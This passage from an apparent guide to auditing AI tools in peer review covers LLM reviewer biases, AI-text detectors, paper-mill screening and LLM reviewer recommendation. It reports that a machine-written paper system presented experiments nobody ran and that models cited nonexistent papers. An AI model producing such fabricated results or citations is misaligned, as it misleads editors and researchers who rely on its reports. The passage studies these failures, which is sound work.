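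Interdisciplinary papers are hard for any scoring tool to judge, because experts from each field may expect the paper to meet all of their own standards. The best available baseline comes from human decisions. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, in *Topic and Knowledge-Base Interdisciplinarity in Manuscripts Submitted to Physical Science Journals*, presented at the Peer Review Congress, examined 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 IOP journals from 2018 to 2022. They distinguished whether a paper's topic crosses fields from whether its references do, which people usually combine. They measured both with subject tags from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and controlled for the journal, the number of authors, the authors' past record and other factors.

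An increase of one standard deviation in the range of fields among a paper's references was associated with a 0.9 percentage point higher chance of acceptance, while the same increase in the range of fields covered by its topic was associated with a 1.2 point lower chance. This reduction was smaller when the references were also wide-ranging. Reviewers may welcome ideas from other fields but be less sure how to judge a paper whose topic doesn't clearly belong to one field.

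Both measures were associated with better outcomes at journals that IOP classes as interdisciplinary or multisubject, but with worse outcomes at single-discipline journals. The worse outcomes could reflect legitimate judgements of fit, since a specialist journal does not have to publish work outside its specialty. The sample may also under-represent rejected papers that never appeared anywhere else, because Xiang and colleagues could only include manuscripts they could match to an OpenAlex record.

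A tool trained on these decisions could learn the penalty for mixed topics and apply it at every journal, including those that want such work. A prompted LLM might do better or worse. Word tests like Thelwall's would not detect the penalty, because they check one word at a time and an interdisciplinary paper combines subjects. A publisher could instead calculate Xiang and colleagues' two measures for its past submissions and see whether the tool's scores follow the same pattern as the editors' decisions.

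The main evidence for the effect on a whole conference is a simulation, *Homogenization or Epistemic Pluralism* (2026), which used data from a major computer science conference and varied the share of LLM reviewers on the panels. As that share rose, decisions became more positive and shifted towards applied topics, at the expense of foundational and critical work. The loss of critical work fits the low scores for papers on risk and fairness. But the gain for applied work is the opposite of the pattern in medicine, where the model preferred theory to patient studies. Both findings could be right, because they come from different fields and models, so it is unwise to assume that LLMs have one general preference for theory or for practice.

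One reason to expect a shift is that LLM reviewers are more alike than human reviewers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that their perspectives were less diverse. If one human reviewer is biased against surveys, another may favor them, and an editor can weigh the two reviews. When a journal uses the same model for every manuscript, nothing offsets that model's biases.

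This may harm unconventional work more than most. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) summarises research finding that LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR mentioned originality less, and that LLM-generated reviews at one management journal covered a narrower range of topics. An unusual paper often depends on a reviewer who notices what is new about it and will overlook some flaws.

The same paper describes a randomised trial with more reassuring results at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference. The organisers assigned papers and reviewers either to a policy that banned LLMs or to one that allowed limited use. Allowing limited use made the reviews 5.5–7% longer but left scores and decisions almost unchanged. The reviewers in the trial were still people, so this result does not contradict the simulation. It suggests that the risk to the mix of topics comes mainly from letting a model make the judgement,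 as happens when a scoring tool is used at triage.

### Are low scores for qualitative research a bias?

Qualitative research uses interviews, observation or close reading, usually with few participants, to understand how people think and act. In the REF word study, terms such as "interviews", "themes" and "qualitative" were associated with lower expert grades in several medical fields, in engineering and in parts of the social sciences. Thelwall and colleagues call this worrying but do not claim it proves bias.

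There is a reasonable case for the lower grades. Medicine ranks double-blind trials above interviews because trials are much better at showing whether a drug works. A small study may suggest what to do next but can seldom settle a question, so it is harder to call world-leading. The word test may also exaggerate the gap, because skilled qualitative researchers may name a specific method instead of writing "qualitative" or "themes". Papers that use those general terms would then be weaker, on average, than qualitative papers as a whole.

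The case for bias is that the experts may be applying the wrong standard. A reviewer used to large samples may see fifteen interviews as a small survey and criticise them for not representing the population, when the aim was to understand something a survey would miss. The same reviewer may overlook how carefully the researcher protected the participants or checked an interpretation, and so score the paper too low for rigour.

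A score for soundness should reflect whether a paper's method suits its research question. A journal can fairly mark down an interview study that claims to show that a treatment works. It would be unfair to mark down a study of why patients stop taking their medicine for using interviews, which may answer that question better than a trial could. If a journal prefers large trials because it considers them more important, it should say so in its criteria so that authors can submit elsewhere.

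There is less evidence than expected that LLMs share this preference. Questionnaires, which scored badly in Thelwall's study, are mostly a quantitative method. When he tested each journal separately, each of the terms "qualitative", "interviews", "semi-structured" and "thematic" was associated with higher scores in one of the 15 journals and with lower scores in none. Perhaps the interview studies seemed more thoughtful than the surveys published alongside them. Thelwall notes from the earlier sociology experiment that a prompt that is not worded neutrally can still bias a model's scores towards one school of thought over another.

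A journal that publishes qualitative work can test its tool by asking two or three experienced qualitative researchers to grade about 50 past submissions, and statistical specialists to do the same for 50 quantitative ones. The two panels should first grade a few papers together so that they use the scale the same way. If the tool's scores fall further below the experts' grades for the qualitative papers than for the quantitative ones, the tool is, by those experts' standards, biased against qualitative work. A general panel would be cheaper, but it might share the tool's bias.

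## Testing for bias by language, writing style and integrity signals

A manuscript contains clues to where its authors come from, even when their names are hidden. The fluency of its English depends partly on where they grew up and whether their lab can pay for an editor. Formatting and reference style depend on training, software, and which journals the authors' library can afford. A Gmail address may mean only that an author's university has no reliable email service. If software treats these features as signs of poor work or fraud, they become proxies for nationality or wealth, even though nobody chose either as a criterion.

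In the most careful recent test, LLM reviewers gave native-like and non-native-like English almost the same scores as long as both were grammatical, but they gave lower scores to heavily hedged writing. Two leading commercial AI-text detectors rarely flag prose written without AI, but they often flag prose that an author has polished with AI. Publishers have disclosed much less about the software that screens for paper mills, and no public audit reports its false alarms by country.

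### An early audit of generated reviews

In *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?* (2021), Yuan, Liu and Neubig ran one of the first audits of this kind. They built a system that wrote reviews of machine-learning papers, then compared how it and human reviewers treated papers by native and non-native English speakers. The gap between the two groups was smaller in the system's reviews than in the human reviews for clarity, but larger for originality.

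The audit is mostly of historical interest. The two groups had written different papers, so a gap between them could reflect the research as well as the English, and journals now use far more capable models. But the audit is still a good reason to test each criterion separately, since two changes in opposite directions could have offset each other in an overall score.

### Fluent English and confident English

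*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of comparing different papers by using rewritten versions of the same paper. The researchers took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each in four ways. One pair of versions differed in range of vocabulary and sentence structure, following linguists' findings about native and non-native academic writing. In the other pair, the confident version had more boosters (words that stress certainty, such as "invariably") and the cautious version had more hedges (such as "appears"). The researchers told the model to leave the claims, evidence and length unchanged and to keep every version grammatical.

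Six LLMs then reviewed each version on its own and rated it from 1 to 10. The table shows how often each version of a pair scored higher, leaving out ties, and how often only one version passed a cut-off of 4.5.

| Reviewer | Native-like / non-native-like scored higher | Confident / hedged scored higher | Only confident / only hedged passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% / 14% | 20% / 8% | 5.6% / 1.0% |
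| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% / 21% | 40% / 6% | 21.0% / 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% / 32% | 36% / 27% | 15.1% / 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 24% / 19% | 52% / 9% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 19% / 17% | 36% / 10% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 37% / 34% | 55% / 19% | 19.6% / 7.9% |

All six models showed a statistically significant bias toward confident writing, but none showed one toward native-like English. Gemma and Qwen gave nearly every paper a passing score, which is the only reason they rarely changed a decision. Gemini's ratings of an unchanged paper typically varied by more than a point between runs, so many of its decision reversals were noise. Confident writing led to a net gain of 5 acceptances per hundred papers with Gemini and 18 with Claude.

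The models could evidently tell the native-like and non-native-like versions apart. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked this by telling three of them to give substantial weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native-like version 6.8 times as often as the other, and Claude 4.3 times as often. In the main test, the models also praised the presentation of native-like papers a little more often in their reviews, but this was almost unrelated to the overall rating.

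This is good news for authors who write plain, correct English, but it is weak evidence about authors whose drafts contain real mistakes, because both versions were of publishable quality. Human reviewers may be less tolerant. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Politzer-Ahles and colleagues found preliminary evidence that people rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native.

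The preference for confidence is harder to interpret, because a reviewer can reasonably treat "may improve accuracy" as a weaker claim than "improves accuracy". The hedged versions were also extreme, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals, and in an automated check they were the least faithful to the original facts. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions above them. When the researchers added hedges to confident text, scores fell with all three models they tested, while removing boosters made much less difference. The models therefore mainly penalised heavy hedging, and rewarded extra assertiveness less consistently. An older model's low scores for drily written clinical trials may have a similar cause.

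A penalty for hedging could become a language bias because native and non-native writers tend to express certainty differently, but it is unclear which group would suffer. In this experiment, the native-like versions contained slightly more hedges than the non-native-like ones (2.3 per 1,000 words compared with 1.5). In a smaller test on 126 papers, Claude rated a confident non-native-like version above a hedged native-like one 24% of the time and did the reverse 4% of the time. An author worried about an LLM reviewer would therefore do better to delete some hedges than to imitate a native speaker, though deleting accurate hedges would make the paper less accurate.

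### Machine-written papers and AI polishing

LLM reviewers may also prefer text written by LLMs. In the *LLM-REVal* simulation, Li and colleagues had an LLM system write a counterpart to each of 100 human-written papers, using the same keywords. GPT-5.5 scored the machine-written paper higher in 47% of pairs and the human-written paper higher in 19%. The machine-written papers averaged 5.77 out of 10 and the human-written ones 5.44. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also tended to score the machine-written papers higher, but by smaller margins.

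The researchers then took the 15 pairs in which the machine-written paper had the biggest lead and asked people with graduate-level training to pick the better paper without knowing who wrote either one. Two people judged each pair. They chose the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the machine-written one in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

Those percentages are 17 and 10 judgements out of 30. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, so the check does not establish that people preferred the human papers. The check also used the pairs with the widest gaps, where the LLM was most likely to have overrated the machine-written paper. Still, most of the judgements did not go to the machine-written papers, as they should have if the wide gaps had reflected better research.

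The machine-written papers also reported experiments that nobody had run. To save money, the researchers had the system predict its results, and they capped each claimed improvement at the size of the one in the matching human-written paper. A person reading only the manuscript might also have missed this, but it is rather uncomfortable that these papers received the higher scores.

The paired papers contained different ideas and results, so it is unclear whether the models' preference came from the research or the wording. In a further experiment that comes closer to isolating the wording, Li and colleagues had an LLM rewrite human papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving the reported results. With 40% polishing, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The simulation's acceptance threshold was 6, so a gain of that size could decide a borderline case.

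An author who writes without AI would then be at a small disadvantage against an equally good researcher who uses it. Some authors avoid AI because they do not want to upload unpublished work, and others because they think they should write their own papers. There is no good reason for a scoring tool to give them lower scores for this.

A reasonable counterargument is that the higher score removes a penalty the author should never have faced. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, points out that journals have long expected polished English and that professional editing can be too expensive for researchers who did not grow up with the language. An LLM does much of the same work cheaply.

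Both views could be partly right, and comparing the gains for native and non-native authors would help test them. If polishing adds 0.4 points for non-native authors and 0.1 for native ones, it narrows the gap between them by 0.3. If it adds 0.25 for everyone, the gap stays the same and the tool just gives higher scores to people who use AI. Li and colleagues report one average for all authors, which fits either case.

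### False alarms on human writing

Authors who polish their writing with AI face another risk, since some journals also screen for AI-written text. Detectors can also mislabel a person's own writing as AI-written. The best-known evidence of language bias in detectors is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. According to the summary in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), they ran seven detectors on English-test essays by Chinese students. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays, while the detectors rarely flagged writing by native speakers.

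The likely reason is that these detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how unexpected a language model finds each word. For a text of *N* words, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(word | the words before it))

LLMs tend to produce likely words, so their writing has low perplexity. People with a limited English vocabulary also tend to use common, predictable words, so a detector that relies on perplexity cannot distinguish their writing from an LLM's.

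According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin replied that it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum. If so, the gap would affect most abstracts, which are shorter than that, but not full manuscripts. A journal that screens abstracts because they are easy to extract would then run a greater risk of bias than one that screens full manuscripts.

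Newer tests of commercial detectors are more encouraging. Pratama tested three on 72 abstracts published by 2021, half by authors in English-speaking countries and half by authors elsewhere. GPTZero wrongly flagged none of the abstracts. ZeroGPT wrongly flagged 19.4% of the native abstracts and 13.9% of the non-native ones, while DetectGPT wrongly flagged 27.8% and 36.1%. With 36 abstracts in each group, these gaps of two or three abstracts could easily be due to chance. GPTZero's perfect result also calls for caution, because a detector that wrongly flags 8% of non-native abstracts would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of 36.

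*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on a larger sample of 642 published abstracts and on versions of them that an LLM had refined. It did not separate authors by language.

| Abstracts flagged as AI-written | Pangram | GPTZero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Originals, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| The same abstracts after AI refinement | 64.4% | 37.6% |
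| Originals, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| The same abstracts after AI refinement | 80.1% | 48.5% |

The older abstracts must be human work, and neither detector flagged any of the 306. The flags on recent originals may be correct, since many researchers now write with AI. Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts, compared with 2.1% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues link the higher rates outside the sciences to long words and academic vocabulary. But neither detector flagged any older theology abstract, which suggests that theologians' traditional style alone does not trigger a flag.

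The refined abstracts are difficult to judge because the LLM was told to improve the prose and make it sound more human, but the ideas and findings were still the authors' own. Some journals would want authors to disclose this kind of editing, since it goes beyond correcting grammar. When Karr and colleagues ran the AI rewrites through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, the detectors caught fewer than 4% of them. An author who openly polishes a paper with an LLM is therefore more likely to be flagged than one who disguises the AI text.

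Non-native authors probably have more reason to polish their writing, so they may face more of these flags even if the detector treats everyone's unaided writing alike. Pratama found signs of a further gap in how GPTZero scores polished text. It gave AI-polished abstracts by non-native authors an average AI score of 44.6%, compared with 30.7% for native authors (p = 0.036). The evidence is weak, because the other two detectors he tested showed no significant gap, and the p-value rises to about 0.11 after correction for testing three detectors.

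The false-alarm rate also depends on which label a journal acts on. Some detectors can label a text "mixed" as well as "human" or "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram had very low false-alarm rates on essays from before ChatGPT, but that the rates rose when "mixed" counted as AI. For GPTZero, also accepting less confident verdicts raised the rate about tenfold. A vendor's advertised error rate therefore does not apply to a journal that uses a different label or threshold.

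Free research detectors are much less reliable. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 of them on manuscripts by non-native authors, before and after professional editing by native speakers. The 135,389 pairs came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. On documents from 2018 to 2022, the detectors' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to 100%. Four detectors flagged almost everything, so they are useless for all writers rather than biased against a particular group.

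The before-and-after comparison is more informative because the author and the research stayed the same. Editing lowered the false-alarm rate of the detector MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%, so these detectors were responding to style. Paying for an editor could therefore lower or raise an author's risk of a false alarm, depending on which detector the journal used. Park and colleagues had no comparable manuscripts by native speakers, so their results do not measure a gap between native and non-native speakers.

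Journals rarely say which detector they use or how often it is wrong. There appear to be no public figures on whether Geppetto, Springer Nature's own tool, flags non-native English speakers more often than other authors.

### Paper-mill screening and country of origin

Publishers have good reason to screen out paper mills. The investigative journalism network GIJN reports that an analysis of 53,000 submissions to six publishers found 2% to 46% were suspect, depending on the journal. Wiley has retracted more than 11,300 articles, and its newer tool flags up to one submission in seven. A report for a publishers' association estimates that joint efforts intercept about 1,000 mill submissions a month, as described in Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026). Each fake that gets through takes up reviewers' time and may mislead other researchers.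 Fakes also damage the reputation of honest authors in countries where mills do a lot of business, which gives those authors a particular interest in stopping them.

Chemistry World reports that publishers keep the details of their tools secret so that paper mills cannot adapt. This is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the tools for bias. Frontiers, for example, has added a commercial tool called the Papermill Alarm to its own screening system, according to *Frontiers broadens AI‑driven integrity checks with integration of Cactus’ Paperpal Preflight* (2025). The publisher's paper-mill check flags more than ten data points for people to investigate, but an author can't tell from that number whether country is one of them.

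Publishers and researchers have described some signs of a mill, and honest authors can share most of them:

| Sign | Why it may point to a mill | Honest authors who might share it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-institutional email address | Mills create accounts and write to journals on a customer's behalf | Authors at poorly equipped universities, or with no university |
| Missing or unusual funding statement | No real project lies behind the paper | Researchers without a grant |
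| Stock phrases and a standard layout | Mills produce papers from templates | Authors who learned academic English from model papers |
| Odd technical terms | Paraphrasing software garbles copied text | Authors who relied on poor translation software |

The harm an integrity signal does depends on how narrowly the tool defines it. Eve (2022), in *Paper mills*, reports that at least one Elsevier journal requires every author to use an institutional email address, which excludes anyone who doesn't have one. Abalkina and Kleiner, in *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges*, studied Tanu.pro, one of Europe's largest mills, and traced more than 60 suspicious email domains. The mill creates a unique address for each submission, and the address's country often does not match the authors' affiliations. Checking for those domains or for a country mismatch would catch the mill's papers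 without penalising everyone with a Gmail account.

Odd phrasing can be a fairly safe sign for similar reasons. The computing institute IRIT hosts a screener for "tortured phrases", or garbled technical terms, and its administrators favour new phrases that produce few false alarms. Resemblance to a template is a riskier sign. Plagiarism Today's *Researcher Claims 2% of Published Papers Resemble Paper Mill Works* reports that when the developer of the Papermill Alarm estimated how many published papers resembled mill products, critics worried that the tool would flag genuine studies with a similar template.

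The US House Science Committee (2022) warned that paper mills may pose as translation services for researchers who are not native English speakers. A researcher looking for honest language help could end up with a mill's stock phrases in a real paper.

In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed public account of a screening model. They trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted papers from paper mills and 2,202 presumably genuine ones, and it classified papers with 91% accuracy. They then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers, and it flagged 9.9% overall and 36% of those from Chinese institutions, which works out at about 4% for the rest of the world. Three journals are piloting the model, according to Biocompare's *Machine Learning Tool Exposes Paper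 Mill Activity in Cancer Research*.

Some of that gap is surely real, but the choice of genuine papers makes it hard to know how much. A third came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and another third from four elite journals, including *Cell*. Scancar and colleagues worried that the model would learn to recognise Chinese authors' English, so they added 600 highly cited papers from Taiwan and 101 by Chinese researchers in the elite journals. But the genuine set still contained no ordinary Chinese papers from ordinary journals, so a model could score well by learning to tell modest work in a Chinese style from Nordic or elite work. The genuine papers in the separate validation set also came from the Nordic countries and the elite journals, so the 91% is weak evidence of how often the model would wrongly flag papers by honest Chinese researchers with less famous publications.

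A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *m* be the share of papers that come from mills, *s* the share of mill papers that the model flags, and *f* its false-alarm rate on genuine papers. Then:

share flagged = *m* × *s* + (1 − *m*) × *f*

Suppose a model catches 90% of paper-mill papers and flags 36% of all papers. If it makes no false alarms, 40% of the papers come from mills. If it wrongly flags 30% of genuine papers, only 10% come from mills, and three-quarters of the flagged papers are genuine. The flag rate is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell them apart. Scancar and colleagues rightly call their method a statistical screen and say that a flag is not an accusation of misconduct.

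No public audit reports false alarms by country for the paper-mill detection tools that publishers use. This gap is serious because these tools screen so many manuscripts. Chemistry World quotes a figure of over 125,000 a month for one screening service, so each percentage point of false alarms would affect up to 1,250 manuscripts a month, even if a person later clears them.

A publisher could run such an audit without revealing how its tool works. It would collect manuscripts whose authorship and data it has verified, match them by field and journal across countries, and publish the share the tool flags in each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 1% and 3%, the audit would need roughly 770 genuine manuscripts per group. Verifying that many would be a lot of work for a single journal but manageable for a large publisher.

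### Rewriting one manuscript at several levels of fluency

A journal can test for language bias on a smaller scale by preparing several versions of the same manuscript with the science unchanged. Unedited drafts from willing authors who write in a second language are the best starting material, because they contain the mistakes that Macharla Vasu and colleagues left out.

1. Keep the original draft, with its errors, as version A.
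2. Correct only the grammar and spelling to make version B.
3. Have a professional editor improve version B to make version C, and have an LLM polish version B to make version D.
4. Keep the results, citations, layout and number of hedges the same throughout. Ask a specialist to confirm that all four versions make the same claims with the same certainty.
5. Score and compare the versions as in an identity-swap audit.
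6. Run any AI-text detector and paper-mill screen on the same files.

The score gap between A and B measures the penalty for mistakes, and the gap between B and C measures the reward for fluent style. If D scores higher than C, machine wording probably raises the score, since both versions are polished. Repeating the test with drafts by native speakers would show whether polishing narrows the gap between native and non-native speakers or helps both equally.

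Some penalty for version A may be fair. If the specialist cannot work out what the author did, the draft deserves a low score for clarity. But if the specialist can follow the method, the score for rigour should not fall. To gauge the size of the language effect, the journal can also plant a serious error in the analysis of version C, which is fluently written. If the tool scores that paper above version A, whose science is sound, it is giving more weight to the English than to the science.

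## Choosing and testing a tool that recommends reviewers

A reviewer recommender influences who judges a paper. Most of these tools search a database of publications, but an editor can also ask an LLM for names. Researchers who have audited LLMs as expert finders report that the models favour senior, highly cited scholars and often get a person's field or career stage wrong.

Some of the best evidence that the choice of reviewer matters comes from the biology journal *eLife*. *Gender and international diversity improves equity in peer review* (Murray, Siler and colleagues, 2018) examined 23,873 initial submissions and 7,192 full submissions, and found that editors and reviewers favoured manuscripts by authors of their own gender and from their own country. In a later version of the study, full submissions were 3.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted if the last author, who usually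 heads the laboratory, was a man. The gap was 4.8 points when all the reviewers were men, but smaller and not statistically significant when they included both men and women.

These are associations, and editors choose reviewers by topic, so differences between topics could explain part of them. The estimates are also imprecise, and the difference between all-male and mixed teams could be due to chance. But if the associations are causal, a recommender that mostly suggests American men will help American men who submit papers, even if it has no access to authors' names.

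### From a manuscript to a shortlist

A typical recommender creates a representation of the manuscript, matches it to people's publications, removes anyone with a conflict of interest, ranks the rest and shows the editor a list. Any of these steps can exclude suitable reviewers.

The software represents the manuscript as keywords, subject tags or an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar topics. The embedding of a paper that combines two fields may fall between them, and the reviewers whose work is closest to it may not be experts in either. Topic matching can also miss the person an editor most needs, such as a statistician who has never worked on the disease but would notice a mistake in the analysis.

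The software then compares the manuscript with each candidate's publications. A common measure is cosine similarity, which for a manuscript *m* and a publication *p* is:

similarity = (*m* · *p*) / (|*m*| × |*p*|)

Some tools recommend reviewers by calculating the cosine similarity between the embedding of a manuscript and those of each candidate's papers. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Anyone whose work the database covers poorly is at a disadvantage, including people who publish in regional journals, write books or have only recently finished a doctorate. The way the tool combines a person's papers also affects who it recommends. If it counts only the closest paper, someone with 200 papers has far more chances to match than someone with five. If it averages them all, a researcher who has worked in several fields looks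 like a poor match for each.

The conflict check comes next and usually removes the authors' recent co-authors and colleagues. It often removes established researchers because they have worked with more people. It can also leave no candidates in a small specialty or country, where most experts have worked together.

A journal's values enter most directly through ranking, because the tool may combine topical match with citations, seniority or a record of prompt reviewing. For example, an invented formula might give 70% of the weight to topical match and 30% to citations, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A junior specialist with a match of 0.90 and a citation score of 0.20 gets 0.69. A famous researcher with a match of 0.75 and a citation score of 0.90 gets 0.795 and ranks higher, despite knowing less about the subject. Ranking by past reviews also reinforces itself, since nobody can build a record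 of good reviewing without being invited.

The editor makes the final choice, but mostly from the names near the top of the list. This invented example follows 100 suitable reviewers through the process:

| Stage | Early-career | Established | Early-career share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable reviewers | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| With a usable database profile | 30 | 57 | 34% |
| After the conflict check | 28 | 48 | 37% |
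| In the ten names shown to the editor | 2 | 8 | 20% |

In this case the ranking caused most of the problem, but an editor who saw only the final list might blame the database. Changing the ranking is much easier than improving the database. A journal should therefore ask the vendor for counts at each stage, not just the names the tool displays.

### Asking an LLM for names

An LLM with no database attached skips most of these steps. It generates names from patterns in its training text, so editors can't inspect a list of candidates or see who was excluded. It can name people who don't exist, and it can't reliably check for conflicts of interest.

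*Remembering Unequally* (2025) gives examples of how LLMs respond when asked for a researcher's co-authors. Some responses only referred the user to Google Scholar or PubMed. Another offered five names as a hypothetical example and advised the user to verify them. An editor in a hurry could easily miss that advice. A missing co-author is as much of a problem as an invented one, because an editor relying on the list may invite the author's close collaborator to review the manuscript.

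Some products combine the two approaches by letting an LLM search a database. A journal should find out where a tool gets reviewers' names before deciding how to test it.

### Which physicists the models name

The main evidence on LLMs as expert finders comes from a series of three audits. In the first, *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) tested six open models. They asked the models for the most influential physicists, for experts in a particular field, decade or career stage, and for "twins", people whose careers resemble a given scientist's. They repeated the requests three times a day for about a month and checked the answers against the publication records of the American Physical Society (APS).

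The models mostly named real physicists, but favoured productive, highly cited and senior ones. Researchers in the United States make up about 30% of APS authors but received more than half of the recommendations in every task. All six models under-represented people with Asian names, who form the largest ethnic group in the data, and over-represented people with White names. About half of Gemma 2's recommendations were Nobel laureates. When asked for the top five physicists, four of the six models named only men.

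The models did worse in small fields. All of them were less accurate about physics education research, which has about 1,000 authors in the APS data, compared with 86,000 in condensed matter and materials physics. Gemma 2 cited the same nonexistent paper for every name it suggested in physics education.

The "twins" task is the closest to finding a reviewer for a particular author. When given a randomly chosen man with a Spanish name, the Llama models suggested people with Latino names, apparently because of his name rather than his research. A journal that shows an LLM the title page and asks for suitable reviewers could get the kind of matching by background that worried the *eLife* researchers. It would be safer to show the LLM the text alone and give the authors' identities only to the software that checks for conflicts.

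### Accuracy, diversity and parity

In the second audit, *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) turned this approach into a benchmark called LLMScholarBench. They used it to test 22 models, including versions of DeepSeek, Gemini, Llama and Qwen, on physics, and ran most of them twice a day for 31 days. Three of their nine measures are especially useful for judging a list of reviewers.

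Accuracy is the share of the different names on a list that match a real author in the APS data:

accuracy = matched names / all different names

Diversity measures how evenly the matched people are spread across the categories of some attribute, such as gender. If *p*ₖ is the share of the list in category *k*, and there are *K* categories, then:

diversity = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ / log *K*

It is 0 if everyone is in one category and 1 if all the categories are equally common.

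Parity measures how closely the list resembles a reference population, in this case all APS authors. If *q*ₖ is the population's share in category *k*, then:

parity = 1 − ½ Σ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

A parity of 1 means that the list has the same mix as the population. Diversity and parity can give opposite verdicts. Here are four lists of ten people from an invented field in which 20% of researchers are women, using just two categories:

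| List | Diversity | Parity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 men | 0 | 0.80 |
| 8 men, 2 women | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 5 men, 5 women | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 10 women | 0 | 0.20 |

The list with no women has higher parity than the balanced one. A journal that wants its reviewers to reflect the field should aim for parity, while one that wants mixed panels in a mostly male field should aim for diversity and accept lower parity. A journal should choose between these aims before looking at any vendor's figures.

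A better reference population for a journal than all APS authors would be everyone who is qualified to review the paper and still active. The APS records go back to 1893, so they include physicists who have died. Full citation parity would also be a strange goal, since half of the list would have to come from the less-cited half of all APS authors, many of whom may have written only a paper or two. The 22 models had citation parity of 0.31 to 0.44, compared with 0.54 to 0.70 for gender. This is clear evidence that they recommend prominent people disproportionately, but some preference for experience is reasonable when looking for an expert.

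The accuracy measure can overstate a model's accuracy because it counts a name as correct if it resembles that of any APS author, even if that author isn't the person the model recommended. It can also understate accuracy because it counts a real physicist who has never published with the APS as an error.

On this measure, the models' average accuracy ranged from 0.63 for one version of Qwen 3 to 0.93 for DeepSeek V3.1. Naming a real physicist was much easier than naming one who met the request. These are the averages across models for requests by career stage:

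| Request | Matches a real APS author | Has the right career stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early-career physicists | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Senior physicists | 0.90 | 0.80 |

This result is discouraging for an editor who hopes that an LLM will suggest new people. The answers to early-career requests also changed the most when the researchers repeated the same prompt. The early-career lists were more gender-diverse than the senior lists, but most of the people on them were not early-career researchers.

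### Asking for diversity, or adding web search

An editor who dislikes the first list can change the request. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested this with requests for 100 leading physicists. Asking for equal numbers of men and women increased gender diversity but lowered accuracy, and gender parity barely changed. Asking only for women lowered accuracy further, while asking only for men made little difference. Accuracy was also especially low when they asked for only Black physicists or only people with few citations.

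A general request for a diverse list was less useful than a specific one. The general request improved gender diversity but again reduced accuracy, and it did not reliably improve diversity by ethnicity, publications or citations. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the APS data, because a model that names lesser-known physicists is more likely to name a real one who isn't in those records. But an editor would still have to check more of the names.

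Giving a model web search had roughly the opposite effect. It made the names slightly more accurate in some tasks and reduced gender and ethnic diversity. According to the paper's abstract, search also reduced parity, but in the detailed results parity was mostly stable, with modest declines in some tasks. For lists of 100 names, accuracy barely improved, and both diversity and parity fell. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested search on only two models, both versions of Gemini 2.5, and in most tasks both models produced unusable lists more often with search.

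They suggest that search narrows the list because senior researchers and those in rich countries are more visible online. If so, searching a scholarly database might narrow it less, though the audit did not test one. Increasing the randomness of the models' answers made the lists vary more from run to run, but the mix of people on them stayed about the same.

None of these changes improved both accuracy and parity, but some models scored better than others on both, so a journal doesn't necessarily have to give up one to get the other. DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest accuracy and a gender parity of 0.69, close to the best score of 0.70. Llama 3.3 70B had an accuracy of 0.85 and a gender parity of 0.54. Switching models may therefore help more than rewording the prompt, at least when the models' scores differ this much.

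### The number of names and the editor's location

The third and broadest audit, *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), put 2,160 different prompts to 43 models ten times each, for 928,800 queries in total. The prompts asked for one, five or ten professors in biology, computer science, mathematics, physics, psychology or sociology. They described the user as a recruiter or a doctoral student in one of five countries, and were written in English, Spanish or German.

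The number of names requested had the largest effect on accuracy. Asking for ten names instead of one lowered the share of people from the right field by about 42 percentage points and the share at the right career stage by about 13. Some people counted as outside the field may still have been suitable, because the audit gave each person a single primary field and some of its topics, such as physics education, fall between two fields. Even so, an editor who asks for ten names should expect more unsuitable ones towards the end of the list. Asking for one name ten times might not help, because the model could keep suggesting the same well-known professor.

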